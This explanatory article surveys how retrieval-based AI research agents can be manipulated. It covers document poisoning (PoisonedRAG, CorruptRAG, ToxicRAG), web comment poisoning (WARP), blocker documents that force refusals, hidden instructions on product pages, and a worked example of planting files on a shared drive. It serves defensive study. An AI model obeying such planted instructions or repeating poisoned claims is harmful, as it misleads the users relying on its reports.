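# Securing long-form text generation against manipulation and data leakage

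## How does a system write a long report, and where can it be attacked?

Long-form text generation is the use of a large language model to write whole documents, such as market reports or literature reviews. A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what should follow the text it is given. On its own, a model writes from what it learned in training, which becomes outdated and doesn't include a particular company's files. Developers therefore connect the model to a search system, so that it looks up documents first and writes from them. Deep research agents also plan the research, search over several rounds and deliver a long report with citations. Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft all offer one, and academic groups have released open versions such as STORM.

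The system bases its report on other people's text, so anyone who can place text among its sources may change the report. It also reads private material while sending queries to outside services, and those queries can leak some of that material.

Suppose an analyst at a company that makes forklifts asks for a ten-page report on the market for warehouse robots, covering who sells them, what they cost, and which vendor her company should work with. The system may search the web and read the company's shared files, email and chat. Those files include a memo about a plan to buy one of the smaller robot makers. The generation pipeline is all the steps between her request and the finished text: planning, retrieval, weighing evidence, and writing.

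Her request is ordinary. Microsoft offers an agent, Researcher, for this mix of web and work material. *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark from ServiceNow Research and several universities, consists of 100 such tasks. Each task involves an invented company whose relevant facts are scattered across 3 to 16 files in formats like spreadsheets, slide decks and chat logs.

### From request to report

The system first splits the request into sub-questions. For the analyst, these might be which firms sell warehouse robots, how prices have moved, and what her own sales team has heard from customers. The agent that comes with *DRBench* can write either a short list of self-contained questions or a longer plan that names areas to investigate, the sources it expects to find, and a test for when each area is done. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, describes an option that lets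 the user read and change the plan before any searching starts. This gives the analyst control over only the initial plan, because the agent keeps deciding what to look up after it starts reading.

The system next retrieves documents, commonly in one of two ways. Keyword search scores documents by the words they share with the query. It will find an exact product number but miss a memo about "driverless pallet trucks" when the query is "warehouse robots". The other method represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists.

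Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching passages relevant to a question and giving them to a language model to write from. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for the embedding version. The system computes an embedding for every document in its knowledge base, the collection it retrieves from, and stores these in a database. It then computes an embedding for each question, compares it with the stored ones and picks the *k* closest documents. The model receives the question and those documents together. The answer is y = G(q, R(q, D)), where q is the question, D the knowledge base, R the retriever and G the language model. The comparison doesn't measure truth, so a false passage about robot prices can be just as close to a question about robot prices as a true one.

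On the web, the agent usually works through a search engine. It sends a query, gets back a list of titles, addresses and snippets, and can then fetch the full text of any page on the list. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent's choices to search, fetch, or stop. The wording of the queries matters a good deal. In one *DRBench* task, about how a grocer could use the American food-traceability rule FSMA 204, the agents searched for phrases like "food safety best practices" and never found the rule.

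*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that a snippet is about 25 words long, and sometimes the snippet is all the agent gets. Reddit blocks simple page requests, so the three open systems in the study (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) see only the snippet of a Reddit thread by default. When the systems do get full pages, there is too much text, and each system trims it differently. STORM joins the pages and cuts the result off at 4,000 words. Co-STORM cuts at 1,000 words for each turn of a dialogue between its agents, though leftover text can come back in a later turn. OmniThink splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three with the closest embeddings for each section of the report. So a sentence's chance of reaching the model depends heavily on its position in the text for STORM and Co-STORM,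 and on how well its wording matches the section for OmniThink.

The system then has to decide which information to trust. For example, one page's estimate of the robot market may be twice another's. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most systems have no separate procedure for this and rely on the model's implicit judgment of which source looks authoritative, recent or consistent with the others. An earlier survey, *Deep Research* (2025), treats everything between forming a query and writing the report as one stage of web exploration. Luo and colleagues split that stage in two because fetching a bad page and trusting it are different failures.

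The second failure happens without any attacker. Yu and colleagues collected the full working logs of two research agents on 100 report-writing tasks and had GPT-5 label the errors. One agent overlooked contradictions or relied too heavily on an early or prominent source in 10 of the 100 runs, and the other did so in 23. In a separate test on hard-to-find facts, an agent running on GPT-5-mini relied on snippets without properly opening the sources in 20 of 100 tasks. An attacker could exploit these habits, though the counts are rough because a language model did the grading.

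The *DRBench* agent writes its report as the last step. It queries its own store of findings, drafts the report from the results, and uses a tracking system to tie each claim to a source, though the source may not support the claim. With GPT-5 as its model and no planning module, the agent recovered 37% of the facts that the benchmark's makers counted as necessary, and the cited document supported 72% of its claims. Newer models may well do better. Still, an analyst cannot infer from a gap or a wrong figure alone that somebody attacked the report.

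### What changes when the answer is long

An ordinary RAG system retrieves once per question and returns a few sentences. Deep research takes tens to hundreds of retrieval rounds, according to Luo and colleagues, and each one can bring in more outside text. Google estimates that its agent makes about 80 search queries for a typical task, and that the more thorough version makes up to 160. The agent that Yu and colleagues studied most closely averaged between 42 and 62 steps, depending on the benchmark, even when it only had to find a fact.

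However, more searching does not bring in proportionally more sources. On 176 questions, Zhang and colleagues counted 28.4 distinct pages per question for STORM, 12.5 for Co-STORM and 5.9 for OmniThink. A single page can strongly influence a report that appears to draw on many sources.

The searches also depend on each other. In the RAG formula above, q is the user's question and does not change. A research agent instead chooses each action based on the original question, everything it has observed, and everything it has already done. If the analyst's agent reads early on that cold-storage warehouses are the fastest-growing customers, its next five queries may be about cold storage, and the report gains a section she never asked for. This is good research if the claim is true, but it also means that whoever wrote the early page has influenced what the agent reads afterwards. What the agent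 reads also affects when it stops. Microsoft describes Researcher as looping through reasoning, retrieval and review, with findings on a scratch pad, until more research seems unlikely to turn up anything new.

The number of claims also makes a long report hard to check. Zhang and colleagues counted 5,157 citations in 176 reports from Gemini Deep Research, or about 29 per report. OpenAI's agent gave 748 on the same questions, or about four per report. At five minutes a citation, the analyst would need nearly two and a half hours to check 29 citations, in a report that by Google's account usually takes under 20 minutes to produce, so she will check a few or none. Luo and colleagues point out that the correct citations around a false claim can then make it seem credible.

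### What needs protecting

*Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the three properties that computer security traditionally distinguishes to systems that write from retrieved text.

Integrity means that the report's claims rest on credible evidence and that no outsider has manipulated them. The analyst's report loses integrity if a robot vendor praises itself under a false name in a forum thread and the report recommends that vendor as a result. Luo and colleagues list fair product ranking as a separate goal because the money at stake gives many people a reason to interfere.

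Confidentiality means private material reaches only people with a right to see it. If the agent reads the memo about the purchase and then searches the web for the target's name together with "acquisition price", the query puts the plan in the search provider's log. The user may not know what the agent has read. Microsoft states that Researcher falls back on archived email when the main inbox holds too little. Google advises caution when letting its agent summarise sensitive internal data while it can also browse the web, which is what the analyst has asked for.

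Availability means that the system delivers a usable report at reasonable cost and speed. A web page that leads the agent into one side question after another can use up the budget before the agent finishes the analyst's ten-page report.

### Who the attackers are

Luo and colleagues rank attackers from weakest to strongest by what they can do. Applied to the analyst's report, the ranking looks like this.

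| Power | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish a page | Put up a "buyer's guide" to warehouse robots and hope that the search engine ranks it |
| 2. Edit a page others own | Add a comment to a forum thread that already ranks high |
| 3. Insert search results | Buy an advertising slot, or run a search proxy that slips entries into the list |
| 4. Use the system as a customer | Log in and ask questions designed to extract files or produce harmful text |
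| 5. Observe its queries | Read the search log and work out what the company is planning |
| 6. Control a supplier | Change what the search service, page fetcher or a helper agent returns |

The step from the first power to the second is bigger than it looks, because a new page has to compete for a place in the search results, while a comment on a popular thread inherits the place the thread already holds. The later powers are less clearly ordered by strength. An observer cannot change the report and threatens only confidentiality, so the forum commenter is the greater threat to the analyst's choice of vendor. The supplier could do nearly everything the others can, but none of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed looks at that case.

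The list was written with the open web in mind, but the company's own files are not safe either, because outsiders send the analyst email and attachments all day. Google warns that an uploaded document may contain hidden text meant to manipulate the agent's output.

Attackers who can get text in front of the model can use it in two basic ways. In poisoning, they place false or slanted text where the system will retrieve it, and the model uses it as evidence for the report. In indirect prompt injection, they hide instructions in material the system reads. This attack succeeds when the model fails to distinguish the text it should report on from the commands it should obey.

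### Why success rates do not compare

Studies of these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal is reached. Much of that number can come from the power that the researchers granted the attacker at the start. Zhang and colleagues, whose attacker wants a product's name to appear in the report, break the rate into two factors:

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure)

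Exposure means that the search returns the attacker's text to the agent. The second factor is the chance that the name then appears in the report.

Suppose a paragraph praising a fictitious robot maker gets that maker into the report half the time once the agent receives it. An attacker who publishes the paragraph on a new page that turns up in one run out of ten succeeds in 5% of runs. An attacker who can insert search results has an exposure of 100%, meaning the agent receives the paragraph in every run, and succeeds in 50%. The paragraph and the system are the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes from exposure alone. The amount of text matters too. Luo and colleagues argue that for agents that search repeatedly, evaluators should count how many entries the attacker can insert per round, because later reading often dilutes a single planted page.

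What an attacker knows also affects the success rate. Xu and colleagues distinguish attackers who know the exact question in advance from attackers who push a claim, such as "this product is worth buying", across many future questions whose wording they can't predict. Most of the research they survey assumes the attacker knows the question. Nobody outside the forklift company knows how the analyst phrased her request, so her situation is closer to the second kind of attack, which is harder to carry out. Arzanipour and colleagues also distinguish attackers who can only send queries and read the answers from attackers who can inspect the internals of the retriever and the model.

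Finally, the attacker's goal differs between studies. One study counts a success when the report cites the planted page, another when it names the product, and a third only when it puts the product first. Luo and colleagues ask that every study state the attacker's knowledge and power. Studies should also state the attacker's exact goal.

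## How does false text in a document collection reach the answer?

A document planted in a knowledge base, such as the forklift company's shared files, affects an answer only if the retriever picks it for the question and the model then relies on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack designed to meet both conditions, and later studies of stored collections compare their own attacks with it.

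### The two conditions

The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* chooses a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the collection. The attacker cannot read the collection or query the model that answers from it.

The retrieval condition requires the planted text to be among the *k* passages most similar to the question. The generation condition requires the model to give the false answer when the planted text is its only source. These conditions can conflict, because a text that just repeats the question is as similar to it as possible but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each planted text P by placing two pieces, S and I, one after the other (P = S ⊕ I).

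The text I is a false passage of about 30 words, meant to satisfy the generation condition. The attacker has a language model write it, then gives a model the passage and the question. If the model doesn't give the false answer, the attacker asks for a new passage. This took between one and three queries on average.

S serves the retrieval condition. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the question itself as S. An attacker with a copy of the retriever, and many are public, can search for better wording:

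S = argmax Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I))

Here f_Q and f_T turn the question Q and the planted text into embeddings, and the attacker looks for the S′ that brings the two embeddings closest together.

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of search questions with answers in Wikipedia. They added five texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468. Google's PaLM 2 model, working from the five passages closest to the question, gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, whether or not the attacker had a copy of the retriever. When each planted text included the question itself, the attack also succeeded on 99% of questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several passages, and on 91% from MS-MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web texts. A large collection offers little protection because a planted text only has to rank among the few passages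 closest to the question.

On Natural Questions, the retriever always found texts that only repeated the question, but these texts produced the false answer 3% of the time. The false passage alone produced it 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, the false passage alone succeeded every time, because the passages were already similar enough to the questions for the retriever to find them without the repeated question.

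### A worked example

Suppose the analyst asks which warehouse robot breaks down least often, and the system retrieves five passages. The robot makers, Alder and Birch, and the scores are invented for this example. Someone working for Birch has emailed two documents, which a colleague saved to the shared drive.

| Passage | Similarity | Most reliable maker | Retrieved before | Retrieved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
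| Planted document 1 | 0.91 | Birch | – | Yes |
| Planted document 2 | 0.89 | Birch | – | Yes |
| Test report | 0.84 | Alder | Yes | Yes |
| Maintenance log | 0.81 | Alder | Yes | Yes |
| Buying guide | 0.78 | None named | Yes | Yes |
| Service invoices | 0.75 | Alder | Yes | No |
| Customer survey | 0.72 | Alder | Yes | No |

Before the attack, four passages favour Alder and none favours Birch. Afterwards, two favour each. The invoices and the survey are still on the drive, but the model no longer receives them. A third planted document would displace the buying guide and give Birch a majority.

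Zou and colleagues found that the attack's success rate rises with the number of planted texts among the five retrieved passages, and is very high once there are more than three. Retrieving more passages adds genuine ones but doesn't fully solve the problem. With 50 passages, of which about five were planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

### When one document is enough

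*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the PoisonedRAG attack works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. Its own attack, CorruptRAG, needs only one document per question. That document calls the correct answer outdated and presents the false one as current, which gives the model a reason to disregard the texts that contain the correct answer.

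In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in a longer story. They write a document that states the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly endorse the false answer. In their example, the passage says that older cast lists credit Greg Wise as Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. It then describes supposedly newly catalogued studio contracts and says that Hugh Grant played the part.

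In tests on four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) with one such document per question, ToxicRAG succeeded on 86–91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74–80% from HotpotQA and 61–63% from MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG, also with one document, succeeded on 22–46%. So a planted text doesn't need a majority, though it does much worse without one. The most similar text was not always the most effective. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's planted document ranked first for 90% of questions and ToxicRAG's for only 47%, yet ToxicRAG changed far more answers.

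These success rates probably overstate the danger, because the collections were tiny. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues put 100 planted documents beside 115 to 127 genuine ones, so nearly half the collection was false. The attack succeeded least often on MS-MARCO, where they used 9,139 genuine passages. They also ran each test only once. With one model, the success rate on Natural Questions was 88% in the main test and 71% in another with apparently the same settings, so a lead of five or ten points over a rival attack is weak evidence of a better attack.

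### What more honest text does

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 attacks under the same conditions in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They used five question sets and made two larger versions of each by adding texts that contain the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini answered from the five closest passages. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions.

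| Attack | Original | More correct texts | Many more |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Planted instruction to give the false answer | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a language model | 88% | 50% | 20% |

In the original collection, the system usually retrieved one correct text per question, which left four places for planted ones. In the larger versions, correct texts displaced most of the planted ones and contradicted those that remained. The reworded CorruptRAG document held up best, and on MS-MARCO it still succeeded 44% of the time in the largest version.

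The facts most exposed to false text are therefore those that few documents cover. Dozens of pages may give the price of a popular robot, while a small maker's finances may appear in a single file. A long report needs many facts that are as poorly documented as those finances.

PoisonedRAG's 62% on the original collection is also well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. Zhang, Xin and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the language model and its settings. PoisonedRAG's success rate ranged from 54% to 76% across the ten models they tried. Planted instructions succeeded 65% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 83–94% of the time with the other models, but Claude still gave PoisonedRAG's false answer 56% of the time. A model that resists commands in its sources can still repeat a false claim from them, because it is meant to use the claims in its sources. All ten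 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### From one answer to a whole topic

A question such as "who runs this company?" has one right answer. The analyst's report will also contain judgments, such as whether warehouse robots are worth their cost, and an attacker may want to bias all of them in the same direction.

*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacks a set of related questions by editing five documents that already take the attacker's side. The attacker can query the system and see which documents it used. A language model works the topic's main themes into each document while keeping its stance. The attacker then adds a string of about ten tokens (words or word fragments), computed with a public ranking model, to make the document more similar to all the questions at once.

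Researchers tested more than 80 controversial topics from the debate site ProCon.org, with up to 40 questions on each. The system retrieved three documents per question. With the most vulnerable retriever, the share of retrieved documents supporting the attacker's position rose by 22 to 26 percentage points.

A separate model scored each answer as 0 for opposing, 1 for neutral or 2 for supporting, and the researchers measured how far the scores moved. They moved by about 0.24 even without an attack, because the answering model doesn't respond the same way every time. With the attack they moved by about 0.49, so the attack added roughly 0.25, as if one answer in four had shifted from neutral to one side. PoisonedRAG, adapted to the same task, added 0.09 to 0.14. The measure ignores direction, so some of the movement may not have helped the attacker, but when the researchers looked more closely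 at one topic, the answers had shifted to the intended side.

Gong and colleagues also had 54 students use either a clean or a poisoned system and then rate their views from 0 to 1. Support for vegetarianism averaged 0.45 in the clean group and 0.61 in the group whose system was poisoned to favour it. Support for colonising space averaged 0.76 in the clean group and 0.59 in the group whose system was poisoned to oppose it. With 27 students in each group, some of the difference may reflect views they already held.

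The questions on each topic resemble the sub-questions that a research agent writes when it plans a report. If most of the answers favor one side, several sections of the report may too. However, the answers were graded separately and never combined into one text, so the experiment can't show how much of the slant would remain in a full report.

### Documents that stop an answer

A planted document can also keep the system from answering at all. Many RAG systems, including the one in *PoisonedRAG*, have a standing instruction to reply "I don't know" when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes "blocker" documents that trigger this kind of refusal even when the collection contains the answer.

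One part of the blocker gets it retrieved, and the other is a string of 50 tokens that starts as a row of exclamation marks. The attacker changes tokens, checks how the system responds, and keeps changes that bring the response closer to a refusal. The search ends when the system answers "I don't know", which took 160 rounds on average. The finished string needn't contain any instruction, so a filter that looks for commands may miss it. But the attacker has to send the system many queries, which its operator could notice.

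The study counts a question as jammed if the system answered it before the blocker was added but not afterwards. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, blockers made by this kind of search succeeded on 59% of the Natural Questions set, and blockers with an explicit instruction to refuse succeeded on 85%. Both rates fell to 3% or less when the collection contained more correct texts. Xu and colleagues describe a related attack, MutedRAG, in which the planted text makes the model refuse by triggering its own safety rules.

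A refusal is easy to miss in a long report. If a robot maker blocks questions about its product recalls, an analyst may get nine good pages and one line saying that no recall information was available. She would probably conclude that there had been no recalls, or that nobody had written about them.

### Which real systems are exposed

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker can add text to the collection and knows the question in advance, and that the system searches only once. The experiments met these conditions in research set-ups. Zou and colleagues built their own Wikipedia chatbot from a 2018 copy of the encyclopedia, and Lu and colleagues did not plant any text in a live service.

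Some document collections are easy for an attacker to add text to. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. In a company, an employee can add a file, and so can an outsider if the system indexes incoming email. An employee who saves a malicious attachment may see nothing wrong with it. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that hide text in common file formats until the system converts the file for indexing. Some agents also store past conversations and retrieve them later, which lets users plant text by chatting. A manufacturer's assistant that retrieves only from the company's approved manuals is much harder to attack this way.

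The attacker needs to know the subject of a question but not its exact wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each question, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Of 1,000 other questions, only 0.3% led the system to retrieve a planted text, and none of the answers changed.

Repeated searching weakens these attacks more. Zou and colleagues tested an agent that writes its own search queries and can search several times before answering. The attacks' success rate dropped to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. Zhang, Xin and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded less often in conversations where the system rewrites each question using the earlier ones, because the planted text matches the original wording.

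A customer-support assistant that draws on a public help forum meets all three assumptions. Customers can post there, they ask the same questions every day, and one search usually answers them. An assistant that answers staff questions about holiday rules meets the last two, but the attacker would probably need to be an employee. The analyst's research agent is a harder target, because an outsider can only guess at her topic and can't predict the queries the agent will write. But it also searches the live web, where an attacker needs no access to the company's files.

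## Can an outsider poison a report through the open web?

An outsider can't predict the agent's queries but may not need to, because different queries on the same subject often return the same few pages. Many of these pages are user-generated content (UGC), such as forum threads and wikis, which the public can write to. Zhang and colleagues built an attack, Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP), that exploits this overlap. The attacker adds a short text to a page that agents already find.

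### How WARP works

The attacker first collects questions that people might ask about a topic, runs searches for them, and notes which UGC pages keep coming back. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a page's recurrence:

ρ_A(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) × Σ_{q ∈ Q} 1[u ∈ R_A(q)]

Q is the set of questions, and R_A(q) is the set of pages that agent A retrieves for question q. The bracketed term is 1 if page u is in that set and 0 otherwise, so recurrence is the share of questions for which the agent retrieves the page. A forum thread about warehouse robots that turns up for 8 of 11 questions has a recurrence of 8/11, or about 0.73. It then has a good chance of also turning up for the analyst's question, which the attacker has never seen.

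Next, the attacker writes a short passage that promotes a product, matches the style of the page, and is general enough to suit any question on the topic. He posts it as a Reddit comment or a Wikipedia edit. He needs only an ordinary user account and the same search engine the agent uses.

In one test, the researchers added a 12-word sentence to the search snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin, Texas. The sentence praised Sol Azteca, a restaurant that doesn't exist. Co-STORM's report on the best Mexican food near Austin then named several real restaurants and described Sol Azteca as highly recommended, citing the Reddit thread.

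### What the experiments measured

The researchers chose topics where people often want advice from other users and where manipulation could be profitable. They tested 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps, cryptocurrency and how to cancel an internet contract. STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink answered every question using Google results, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model.

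Before any attack, user-generated content (UGC) made up 17–23% of the pages the three systems retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. For each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a UGC page that the system retrieved for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 recurring pages in common, so a single edit to one of those pages could affect users of both systems.

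The researchers put a program between each agent and its search service instead of posting anything on the real web. The program added the planted text to what the agent received only when a search returned the target page. The target was the UGC page that the system had retrieved most often for that topic, and the text promoted an invented product or service.

Co-STORM's searches returned the target page in 60.6% of runs, and 50.6% of the reports from those runs named the product:

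P(mention) = 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307

So 30.7% of all its reports named something that doesn't exist. The table gives the results for three versions of the attack.

| Planted text | System | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 13 words in one page's snippet | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
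| About 13 words in three pages' snippets | Co-STORM | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| | STORM | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| | OmniThink | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| About 130 words in three full pages | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

When the attacker changed one page, 34–61% of all reports cited that page and 22–37% named the product. Among reports where the agent was exposed to the changed page, 38–51% named the product, but the paper's abstract wrongly describes this range as the share of reports that cited the planted text. Mentions measure harm better than citations because an agent can cite a changed page for its genuine text. Co-STORM cited the target page every time it retrieved the page, but named the product only about half the time.

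In the full-page test, the researchers put the planted text at the end of whole Reddit threads, which were typically about 1,000 words long. The planted text made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of the words the agent retrieved, yet 18–31% of reports named the product. The systems don't separate one user's comment from the rest of a thread, so when they accept a page, they also accept the planted comment.

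The topic made a large difference. With one snippet changed, STORM named an invented roadside assistance service every time it was exposed to the text, but it never named an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are less likely to accept claims about unknown cryptocurrencies. None of the systems retrieved the target page for weight-loss supplements. The researchers think sites such as those of health authorities dominate the results for that topic.

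They later ran a test on supplements, because moderators of Reddit supplement forums had said that companies were already planting text for AI systems. The researchers adapted 460 questions from real posts, mostly about compounds with little reliable evidence behind them, and tried to get Co-STORM to name a compound that doesn't exist. The planted text reached the agent in 99 runs (21.5%), and 46 reports (10% of all runs) named the compound. When the text reached the agent, the report named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the 50.6% in the main test. The attack did worse overall because these questions were more varied and fewer of them led to the same pages. An attacker who wants to influence a broad subject should probably expect a success rate nearer 10% than 30%.

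Several features of the simulation helped the attacker. Every snippet from a target page contained the planted text, whereas a real search engine might show a different part of the thread. The researchers picked target pages from the agents' own search records for the test questions, and the model that wrote the planted passages saw 80% of the questions on each topic. The simulation had no moderators to delete the text and no delay before a search engine indexed it. But the researchers always put the text at the end, while a real attacker could use fake accounts to vote a comment to the top of a thread. All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model.

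### Are the commercial agents exposed too?

Zhang and colleagues also checked which pages two commercial agents cited on the same questions. UGC accounted for 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. Gemini cited recurring UGC pages on every topic, and 19 of its reports cited the same YouTube video about cancelling an internet contract.

Gemini therefore looks like the easier target, but citations show only part of what an agent reads. OpenAI's agent might draw on Reddit threads without citing them. Or it might avoid such pages, which would make WARP much harder.

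Both agents search from their companies' own servers, where an outsider can't insert a program between the agent and the search results, so the researchers attacked neither. The alternative was to post false text on real pages and wait for search engines to pick it up, which Zhang and colleagues considered unethical because real people would read it too. Luo and colleagues found no end-to-end poisoning test of a commercial product in the 34 studies they reviewed. The success rates for STORM and related systems can't be used to estimate how often poisoning would work on the commercial agents, because those agents use different models and select sources differently.

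### Does a better model ignore the planted page?

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 language models on 300 test cases. Each case has a harmless question and a bad outcome that the agent should avoid, such as repeating misinformation, passing on a disguised advertisement or following a hidden instruction. For each case, a language model wrote one unreliable web page. The researchers added this page to the end of the genuine results for the agent's first search only, so that later searches could contradict it.

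The agent always receives the bad page, so these success rates can be compared with WARP's second factor, the rate of mentions given exposure. With GPT-4.1-mini, the bad outcome occurred in 90.5% of trials when the system searched once and answered, 77.8% when the model could decide to search up to three times, and 57.4% in a deep research setup that planned its searches and reviewed the results.

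The deep research setup resisted the attack better mainly because it searched more. When the researchers made both multi-search setups run nine searches, the attack succeeded 36.7% of the time against the simpler one and 46.2% of the time against deep research. More searches bring in more genuine pages, which seems to have protected the agent more than the planning did.

The choice of model mattered even more. In the setup that let the model decide when to search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 4.6%. GPT-5 in the same setup never followed a hidden instruction, though it was still affected by other kinds of bad content. Misinformation was the most dangerous category on average. Adding a warning about unreliable sites to the prompt made little difference. Having GPT-4.1-mini screen the pages first cut the attack success rate by about half, though it caught only 44%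 of the bad pages.

The rates are high partly because Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had already produced the bad outcome, so similar models were likely to fail as well. They say the results show how susceptible agents are in a simulation, not how often such failures happen in real use.

In one test of ordinary searches, 380 of 8,933 highly ranked results for typical questions (4.3%) came from content farms, which publish large amounts of shallow text to earn advertising money, or from similarly poor sites. In another test, turning search on changed a model's yes-or-no answer to 46 of 1,000 health questions, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. Nobody had planted anything for these tests, so a report can be bad even if no attacker targeted it.

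### Why sellers are tempted

Companies have long paid for search engine optimization, which aims to move their pages up a list of results. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO* and tested nine ways of rewriting a page. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a question and had it write an answer with citations. They measured a page's visibility as its share of the words in the answer, with more weight for sentences near the top.

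An unchanged page had an average visibility of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Repeating words from the query, an old trick for search engines, lowered it to 17.7%. On Perplexity, a commercial search service, quotations raised visibility from 24.1% to 29.1%. The models are out of date, so these numbers are weak evidence about today's systems. But the practice is hard to police, because a page with good statistics may deserve more attention, and honest and dishonest sellers can use the same technique. In one of the paper's examples, the visibility of a passage about robots at work rose by 65.5% after the addition of an unsourced claim that their involvement had increased by 70%.

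Later methods automate the rewriting. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) presents AutoGEO, a system that works out what a given search engine favors and rewrites pages to match. But most GEO studies keep the set of retrieved pages fixed, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out, and so assume an exposure of 100%. GEO was nearly ineffective when Luo and colleagues tried it on research agents in a sandbox, with the same budget as other attacks.

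*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) studies what happens when rival sellers all try to manipulate the same system. The researchers published pages for invented cameras on their own website and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to recommend one. A hidden instruction on a camera's page made Copilot 2.5 times as likely to recommend it as a comparable camera. When an invented camera competed with models from brands such as Nikon, the instruction raised its recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%. In most of these tests, the researchers told Copilot to search their website, so the tests don't show that a new page could appear in ordinary search results.

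The researchers then had four products compete and varied how many of the sellers cheated. The sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma. An honest seller got more recommendations by cheating, however many others were already doing so, but when all four cheated, each got fewer than if none had. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models tested through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it faced several attacks at once.

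A robot maker faces the same choice. It loses sales by staying honest if its rivals plant praise in forums, and it could gain some by planting praise if they don't. Planted praise makes the forums less useful to the analyst as evidence about robots.

### What has happened on the live web

The best-known case involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish many false stories. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten chatbots audited by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. NewsGuard also alleged that the network publishes these stories to influence AI systems. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, had called this the network's likely main goal a month earlier, according to Meduza's *Russian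 disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claims, and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually while disputing the claims or calling them unverified. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as false. Their own sample is small too, and neither study measured how often ordinary users see such answers. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, August 2026) reports a newer test by NPR and NewsGuard, in which popular chatbots mostly debunked Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search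 results did worse.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. Nearly all the references to Pravda sites appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't reported. The researchers treat this as evidence against deliberate manipulation. But an attacker can look for a data void and fill it, so the two explanations are compatible.

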